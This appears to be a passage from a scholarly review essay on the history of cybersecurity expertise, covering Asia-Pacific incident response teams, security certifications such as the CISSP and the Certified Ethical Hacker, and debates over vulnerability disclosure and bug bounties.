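Teams in Asia had more trouble building relationships through FIRST, which held no annual meeting in the Eastern Hemisphere until 1999. Japan and Korea set up national teams modeled on CERT/CC in 1996, and in 1997 they helped start a regional working group. The group became the Asia Pacific CERT, or APCERT, in 2003, with 15 teams from 12 economies.

APCERT borrowed from the Trusted Introducer but adapted it to a region with larger differences in wealth. APCERT charged no membership fees. A new team applied to the steering committee and became a general member if nobody objected within seven days, and it could later seek full membership through a sponsor. Members also translated for one another during attacks, whereas the European group had given up handling incidents jointly.

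Aid and trade bodies paid for much of the training. The Australian and Japanese teams told governments in 2003 that attackers would target the weakest link, so richer economies had an interest in helping poorer ones. The next year the Australian, Singaporean and Malaysian teams trained people from eight Southeast Asian countries.

The region's teams also cooperated despite political hostility. Nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks over historical grievances, such as after Japan's prime minister visited the Yasukuni shrine, which honors the country's war dead. Yet Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint emergency drill in 2004, a year before their governments agreed that they should cooperate. Professional contact could evidently produce some trust even where political relations were poor.

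### What became global and what stayed regional

Responders had more success agreeing on how to protect messages than on how to describe attacks. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, let teams keep messages secret and confirm who had sent them. FIRST members met to verify one another's PGP keys in 1996, and by 1998 any team applying to join had to supply a key. Teams that had never met could then at least be sure that their messages to each other were authentic.

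Sharing data automatically was much harder. Teams described incidents in different ways, so several could report the same problem without realizing it. In 2000 European responders began work on a common format called IODEF, which later moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force and became an Internet standard in 2007. As more people contributed, they added so many features that Stikvoort joked he "could define my mother-in-law using IODEF". A group of accredited European teams used it to exchange some data automatically, but only after agreeing in detail on how to fill it in. China and Japan added extensions for their own languages. Automatic sharing was probably harder than using PGP because a computer can check a signature without anyone agreeing on what counts as an attack.

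Historians have usually described maintenance as local work, such as housework or a neighborhood repair shop. Slayton and Clarke use the history of response teams to argue that people can also organize maintenance across the world. They attribute the parts that stayed regional to how responders built them, through friendships among neighbors and with money from regional bodies that had their own aims. PGP and the worldwide distribution of security advice are enough to show that global maintenance is possible, but the explanation for the regional parts is harder to establish. Europe and the Asia-Pacific did adapt similar ideas to different funders and needs, but time zones, languages and travel costs also kept teams apart, and would have done so whoever paid for the work.

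The sources are also uneven. Slayton and Clarke draw on oral histories with 17 early leaders, 15 of which they recorded or conducted in 2018, long after most of the events. CERT/CC's archive consists almost entirely of press clippings and its published materials. The European account is the best supported, because minutes from the time confirm much of what people remembered. For example, Cormack was already suggesting at a 2003 meeting that "maybe the concept of trust would not scale" beyond regional groups. The article relies more on annual reports and visitors' impressions for Asia, and the only interviewee it cites from the region is Yurie Ito of the Japanese team. It cites nobody whose team FIRST or the Trusted Introducer turned away, so it is hard to tell whether the entry rules kept out unreliable teams or just unfamiliar ones.

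## Hackers as experts: certification and vulnerability disclosure, 1989 to 2026

Accreditation helped response teams decide which other teams to trust. Companies had a similar problem when hiring individual security workers, since someone who knows how to break into computers may be tempted to do it. From the 1990s, a growing industry certified these workers through exams. *The Paradoxical Authority of the Certified Ethical Hacker* (Slayton, 2017) examines one such certificate, the Certified Ethical Hacker, whose name seems to be a contradiction in terms.

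In July 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret NSA documents the month before, was a Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH). The credential's founders quickly pointed out that holders must follow a code of ethics. Indian newspapers reported with pride that Snowden had trained in Delhi. Slayton sees a tension in these reactions, because the people selling the credential wanted hackers' reputation for technical skill without their reputation for crime.

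### From auditors to ethical hackers

The best-known security certificate, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), began with auditors. William Murray, a leader in a society of computer auditors, recalled suggesting the idea in the mid-1980s, when hackers were starting to make headlines. He wanted to separate professionals from amateurs, meaning hackers, and the auditors took the Certified Public Accountant as their model. In 1989 the society joined other computing organizations to found a certifying body, now called ISC2, which launched the CISSP exam in 1994. The exam drew on 17 specialties, including law, cryptography and ethics, and candidates also had to swear to a code of ethics.

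Employers used the CISSP partly as evidence that technical people would fit into a business. Steve Akridge, a chief cryptologist in the Navy, retired in 1995 after 20 years of service, but employers still wanted him to prove that he could deal with "bottom-line problems". Companies that hired outsiders to test their defenses also preferred CISSP holders, because holders had vowed to report unlawful activity. The vow offered little protection against someone who intended to break it, although that person could lose the certificate.

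Other certificates soon followed. In the 2017 essay, Slayton cites a magazine survey from October 2003 that found 76 of them, 56 independent of any supplier and 20 tied to one supplier's products. In the notes to a dataset she released in 2026, she reports the same survey as finding 36 independent certificates and 22 tied to a supplier. It is unclear which count is right, but by either one, workers had dozens of certificates to choose from within ten years of the first CISSP exam.

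Two companies saw a market for a hacking certificate at about the same time. Intense School, which two brothers and their cousin had founded in 1997, ran information technology "boot camps" and trained people for the CISSP. The three founders had found ISC2 difficult to work with, so they developed an ethical-hacker certification with help from hackers who had military experience. Jay Bavisi, a British-trained legal professional, created the other company, EC-Council. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he wanted to certify people to protect electronic commerce, and EC-Council was offering the CEH by 2003.

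The rivals eventually divided the work. Intense School preferred teaching to building a certificate's reputation, and it became one of EC-Council's authorized training centers. EC-Council approved other companies' courses and ran the exams, so it could expand without opening its own schools. By 2007, people could take CEH courses in more than 60 countries.

### Borrowed prestige and hackers' scorn

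Companies had long paid people to break into their computers, and the US military and other organizations had used such penetration testers since at least the mid-1960s. EC-Council and Intense School aimed their courses more widely, at any professional who might benefit from learning to think like a hacker.

Much of the credential's authority came from the armed forces. When Intense School announced its certification in 2003, it said it had already been training Defense Department and NSA workers for 18 months. A *Forbes* reporter took the course that year at a Comfort Inn outside Washington. The instructor, a 20-year veteran of the Canadian military, taught 18 men and two women. The reporter's classmates included people from the Army, the Air Force, the Commerce Department and Microsoft. The boot camps also imitated hacker life, with all-night sessions and plenty of junk food.

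Many hackers were unimpressed. Pieter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge who also worked for a defense contractor, said the courses taught familiar tools and did not show that anyone had "a strong grasp of security". One CEH holder advised people to be "practical, not certified". The February 2014 hack of EC-Council itself, recounted in Dice's *Is an Ethical Hacking Certification Worth Earning?* (2014), probably added to their doubts.

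Hackers had their own reasons to disparage a certificate that let newcomers buy a title hackers had earned by practice. But employers seem to have partly agreed with them. *Enacting Expertise* (Shires 2018) cites one industry survey in which three quarters of respondents called certificates an effective way to demonstrate skill, and another in which 93 percent thought experience mattered more. These answers are compatible if employers use certificates to narrow the applicants and then look at what the remaining candidates have done. Zatko himself thought the credential was useful for weeding people out.

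The training companies also had to limit their ties to real hackers. When Intense School brought in Kevin Mitnick, a notorious hacker, to help with a course, some corporate customers threatened to cut ties with the school. The founders had doubts about Mitnick too, and stopped working with him. Yet the courses still depended on knowledge from hackers whom customers would not have wanted in the classroom. Ralph Echemendia, who taught for the school, ran an underground hacker meeting because he thought he got "real-world" information there.

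### Certification without a profession

Sociologists use "professionalization" for the process by which an occupation gains control over who may practise it. The usual example is doctors, who organized, set standards for entry, and persuaded governments to keep everyone else out.

Slayton denies that the CEH fits this pattern, for two reasons. First, it was created by entrepreneurs to sell to a much broader group than penetration testers, not by penetration testers to control entry to their work. Second, although American military agencies sent people on the courses, no part of the US government gave EC-Council anything like the monopoly powers she attributes to the American Medical Association, so penetration testers could go on working without the certificate.

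In a talk announced in January 2025, Slayton extended the argument from one credential to the whole market. According to the abstract from Georgia Tech, the industry grew out of problems of trust in the 1980s and 1990s, when companies began relying on computers and workers spread around the world. Governments paid for training and created demand for certificates, but did not authorize any one organization to issue them. Well-known security workers had some power in this market because their names made a certificate credible, but their position was also precarious because companies often put profit ahead of both workers and security.

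The talk does not yet seem to have appeared as an article, but *Cybersecurity professional certification historical data* (Slayton, 2026) provides evidence on the same subject. The dataset covers 466 certifications from 12 countries, from the 1970s to 2025, with the dates when organizations introduced and retired them. Slayton began with the 2003 survey and a list kept by a security professional, then dropped entries with too little to do with security, such as programming certificates. The total includes certifications that no longer exist, so it can't be compared directly with the 2003 figure to measure growth. She warns that a course and a certification may differ in little more than wording.

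Some governments have stayed neutral on certification. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certifications in the field of cyber security* (2020) lists many certificates and states that the government endorses none of them. Britain has been more active, and Warwick CIM's *Professionalisation and Inclusion* describes its policies since 2016 to develop a cybersecurity profession, including more formal education and recognition for people with expertise.

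The clearest challenge to Slayton's account comes from outside the American market. *Should cybersecurity professionals be licensed?*, a post by the conference organizer Black Hat Middle East and Africa, reports that Ghana, Malaysia and Singapore are introducing mandatory certification and licences. This is much closer to what happened in medicine, although governments seem to be initiating it, whereas doctors campaigned for their own monopoly. Slayton's data are poorly suited to detecting such a trend, because her starting lists were oriented toward the United States and she found only a few certifications from the global South.

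In the United States, sellers still respond to new demand with new certificates. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported in July that ISC2 was developing a certificate in securing AI systems but had not yet decided what the exam would cover or who should take it. EC-Council has launched four AI certifications and, in its announcement in The Hacker News, linked them to US government policy on AI training. Both examples fit Slayton's description of a market in which governments encourage demand and leave companies to compete for it.

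Leander (2024) gives certificates a larger role in *Objects at work cybersecurity certificates making topological expertise*, arguing that they help to draw the field's shifting boundaries and direct people into a maze of routes to becoming an expert. This is compatible with Slayton's view that nobody controls entry, but it suggests that certificates can shape an occupation without closing it to outsiders.

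### What to do with a flaw

Hackers also built their reputations by finding vulnerabilities and deciding whom to tell. When someone discovers a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use, what they do next determines who carries the risk.

The finder can keep quiet, but then the hospitals stay exposed without knowing it, and anyone else who finds the flaw can use it. Silence is also risky when the finder is a government. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers claimed to have stolen secret tools from the NSA, and later released one, EternalBlue, that worked against Windows computers. Attackers linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, and Russian-backed attackers then used it in NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

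A private report to the supplier gives the program's developers a chance to fix it. But the supplier may do nothing or threaten the finder with legal action, and the hospitals can't know that they should press for a fix.

Full publication removes that problem, since everyone learns of the flaw at the same time. Hospitals can disconnect the program or demand a fix, and the supplier faces public embarrassment. But attackers learn of the flaw too, so the hospitals with the fewest technical staff are in the most danger.

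Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the supplier first, sometimes through a body such as CERT/CC, and publishes after a delay. In 2000, for example, CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing 45 days after it received a report, even if the supplier had no patch ready. The deadline puts pressure on the supplier, but users remain at risk during the delay, and for longer if they are slow to install the patch.

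Finally, the finder can sell the information. A supplier that buys it through a "bug bounty" program will probably fix the flaw, but a government or criminal buyer will probably keep it secret. The hospitals would then be as exposed as if the finder had stayed silent, and at least one more party would be able to attack them. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act puts its reporting duty on manufacturers, so the finder still has to make this choice.

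### Full disclosure and the anti-security movement

In the early 1990s, prominent computer scientists compared hiring a hacker to hiring a burglar as a bank guard. Hackers changed this image partly through full disclosure, publishing security flaws, often with working exploit code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. The lists also included university administrators and, eventually, representatives of the companies whose products the hackers were breaking. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman treat this openness as one of the main ways hackers became employable security experts. Publicity also helped. The Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* describes hackers courting journalists, releasing sensational tools and publicly criticizing Microsoft.

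By publishing flaws, hackers drew attention away from their own conduct and toward the suppliers' carelessness. This illustrates Slayton's point about how experts gain authority by making risks visible. Disclosure also angered other hackers, who started an "anti-security" campaign against it.

Slayton described this movement to Markoff in the Human Centered interview. She said underground hackers accused the security industry of profiting from their unpaid work and from public fear, and some simply wanted to keep the secret knowledge that got them into systems. She credited this account to Matt Goerzen, a student in Harvard's history of science department who had written much more about the movement. His fullest treatment is an essay in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024), a roundtable published by the history and international relations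 forum H-Diplo.

One of the movement's arguments came from inside the industry. In 1999 the security researcher Marcus Ranum complained that companies were relabelling former "bad guys" as good ones and charging $400 an hour for them. He advised anyone who read about a shocking new flaw to ask whether the person announcing it also sold the solution. In early 2001 an Icelandic hacking group set up an anti-security website that linked to his articles. An anonymous manifesto on the site argued that publishing exploits armed unskilled attackers, and that systems would be safer if hackers kept exploits private.

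Goerzen finds that the people who gathered around the site wanted quite different things. Some feared that a perfectly secure internet would help governments and companies suppress dissent. Others objected that people were posting exploits without the authors' consent, or that hackers were giving valuable work away. In 2003 Digit, a member of the Icelandic group, admitted that the talk of greater security had been a cover for keeping research among the people who did it, so that they could go on using their exploits.

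In 2002 a cruder campaign called Project Mayhem overshadowed these arguments. Its organizers urged supporters to hack respectable researchers, and they published stolen e-mails and files as trophies. They took each break-in as evidence that the underground had more expertise than the industry. Much like the professionals they despised, they were proving their skill by exposing weaknesses in other people's security. So many skilled people were hacked that being a victim became almost a credential.

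The campaign did not stop hackers from joining the industry, and some observers at the time thought that the fear it caused helped security companies sell their services. Its name and methods continued to be used after it ended. In 2015 a hacker called Phineas Fisher published the internal files of Hacking Team, a company that supplied spyware to repressive governments, and a guide Fisher released the next year reused the movement's imagery. Goerzen is cautious about whether the original participants had such politics in mind, and says it is impossible to know how many shared Digit's motives. His caution is sensible, because much of his evidence consists of anonymous texts by people who enjoyed hoaxes.

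### Bug bounties as targets

Slayton credits her point about vulnerability markets to Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University. Supporters of bounties say the payments give hackers a reason to report flaws instead of exploiting them. Ellis argues in the roundtable that a company collecting reports of unrepaired flaws also becomes an attractive target, because a thief can steal the results of other people's expertise.

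His main examples come from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for hundreds of organizations. In 2019 a staff member accidentally disclosed a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a user logged in. A hacker used it to enter a security analyst's account and could have read about flaws that companies had not yet fixed. The hacker reported the problem and received $20,000. HackerOne said the account gave access to fewer than 5 percent of its programs. In 2022 the company disclosed that an employee had copied hackers' reports and resubmitted them under a false name to collect the rewards.

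These cases show that outsiders and staff can get at the stored flaws, but not that anyone has used a stolen bounty report to attack a company. One intruder reported the weakness, and the employee wanted money. Ellis also discusses EternalBlue, which had enormous consequences but came from an intelligence agency. His remedy of repairing flaws quickly would help in either case, because a stolen list would soon lose most of its value. He doubts that this will be easy, because platforms make money by signing up more clients while keeping staff and costs low, and some clients can't keep up with the reports.

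Bounties also transfer risk to the hackers. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interview bounty hunters and compare them to other gig workers, who have little security in their work. They warn that badly designed bounty programs can let companies keep releasing faulty software and rely on cheap outside labor to find the errors. In *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) study the extra coordination that bounty platforms require between hackers and client organizations.

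Goerzen, Ellis and their co-authors provided the detailed evidence on both disclosure topics. Slayton has connected it to the larger question of how experts gain credibility, but her own archival and interview work is much stronger on certification and response teams.

### Many kinds of expert

The roundtable grew partly out of Slayton's NSF project. In their introduction, Slayton and Muller treat expertise as a relationship between experts, other people and the things the experts claim to understand, rather than as a skill that someone has. The contributors apply this idea to cases as different as Belarusian dissident hackers and prisons.

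Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, uses the essays to argue that cybersecurity expertise usually belongs to organizations and depends on a lot of maintenance, which fits well with Slayton and Clarke's history of response teams. He rejects the common belief that this expertise belongs to a few geniuses, since the industry employs more than five million people, many of whom do routine work. He also rejects the common belief that attacking is so easy that expertise hardly matters. If that were true, he argues, the world should have seen many highly disruptive attacks, yet sophisticated attacks on physical systems remain rare.

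The variety is harder to reconcile with her book's thesis that experts win trust by revealing some dangers and admitting that others remain hidden. Jesse Sowell's essay describes engineers who keep internet infrastructure running and gain authority among their peers through operational experience and "rough consensus", without having to break anything. James Shires writes that security experts in prisons work to keep inmates off digital networks altogether. Slayton and Muller list keeping infrastructure reliable, enforcing exclusion and finding new exploits as sources of authority. Shadowing may therefore describe penetration testers and bug hunters better than it describes the whole field.

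Aaron Gluck-Thaler, a historian of science at Harvard, accepts that there are many kinds of expertise but warns against treating them as equals. Some kinds, especially those useful to governments and corporations, have absorbed others. The CEH courses and bug bounties both support his point, since businesses turned hackers' knowledge into a product. But many hackers wanted the steady pay and legal protection that came with it. Slayton and Muller leave open whether the hackers were co-opted or used the system to their own advantage, and the answer probably differs between a well-paid consultant and a bounty hunter whose report earns nothing.

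In a 2018 article, Shires offers another explanation of how experts who are selling something can still seem impartial. He identified 165 cybersecurity conferences in the Middle East between 2007 and 2016 and attended seven, all with sales booths on the outside and lecture rooms within. Speakers disclaimed any "sales pitch" on stage, then returned to their booths and promoted their products. Shires argues that this separation sustains an ideal of pure knowledge, without which clients would have much less reason to believe the experts. Of 1,177 speakers, only 96 had spoken at more than three conferences and in more than one series, so a fairly small group performed this role regularly.

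Like Slayton, Shires thinks experts can gain authority by expressing uncertainty, and suggests that a careful account of risk may persuade people better than exaggeration. He goes further in arguing that the level of risk is partly a result of the experts' performance. Because each new danger they identify creates a need for more experts, he distrusts talk of a "skills gap". In 2015 ISC2, which sells the CISSP, predicted a shortage of 1.5 million security workers by 2020. Shires is right that such surveys help bring in business, but he observed the experts on stage without interviewing them about how they judged risks. The year before his article came out, NotPetya's victims lost billions of dollars, which showed them the danger was real without any persuasion from conference speakers.
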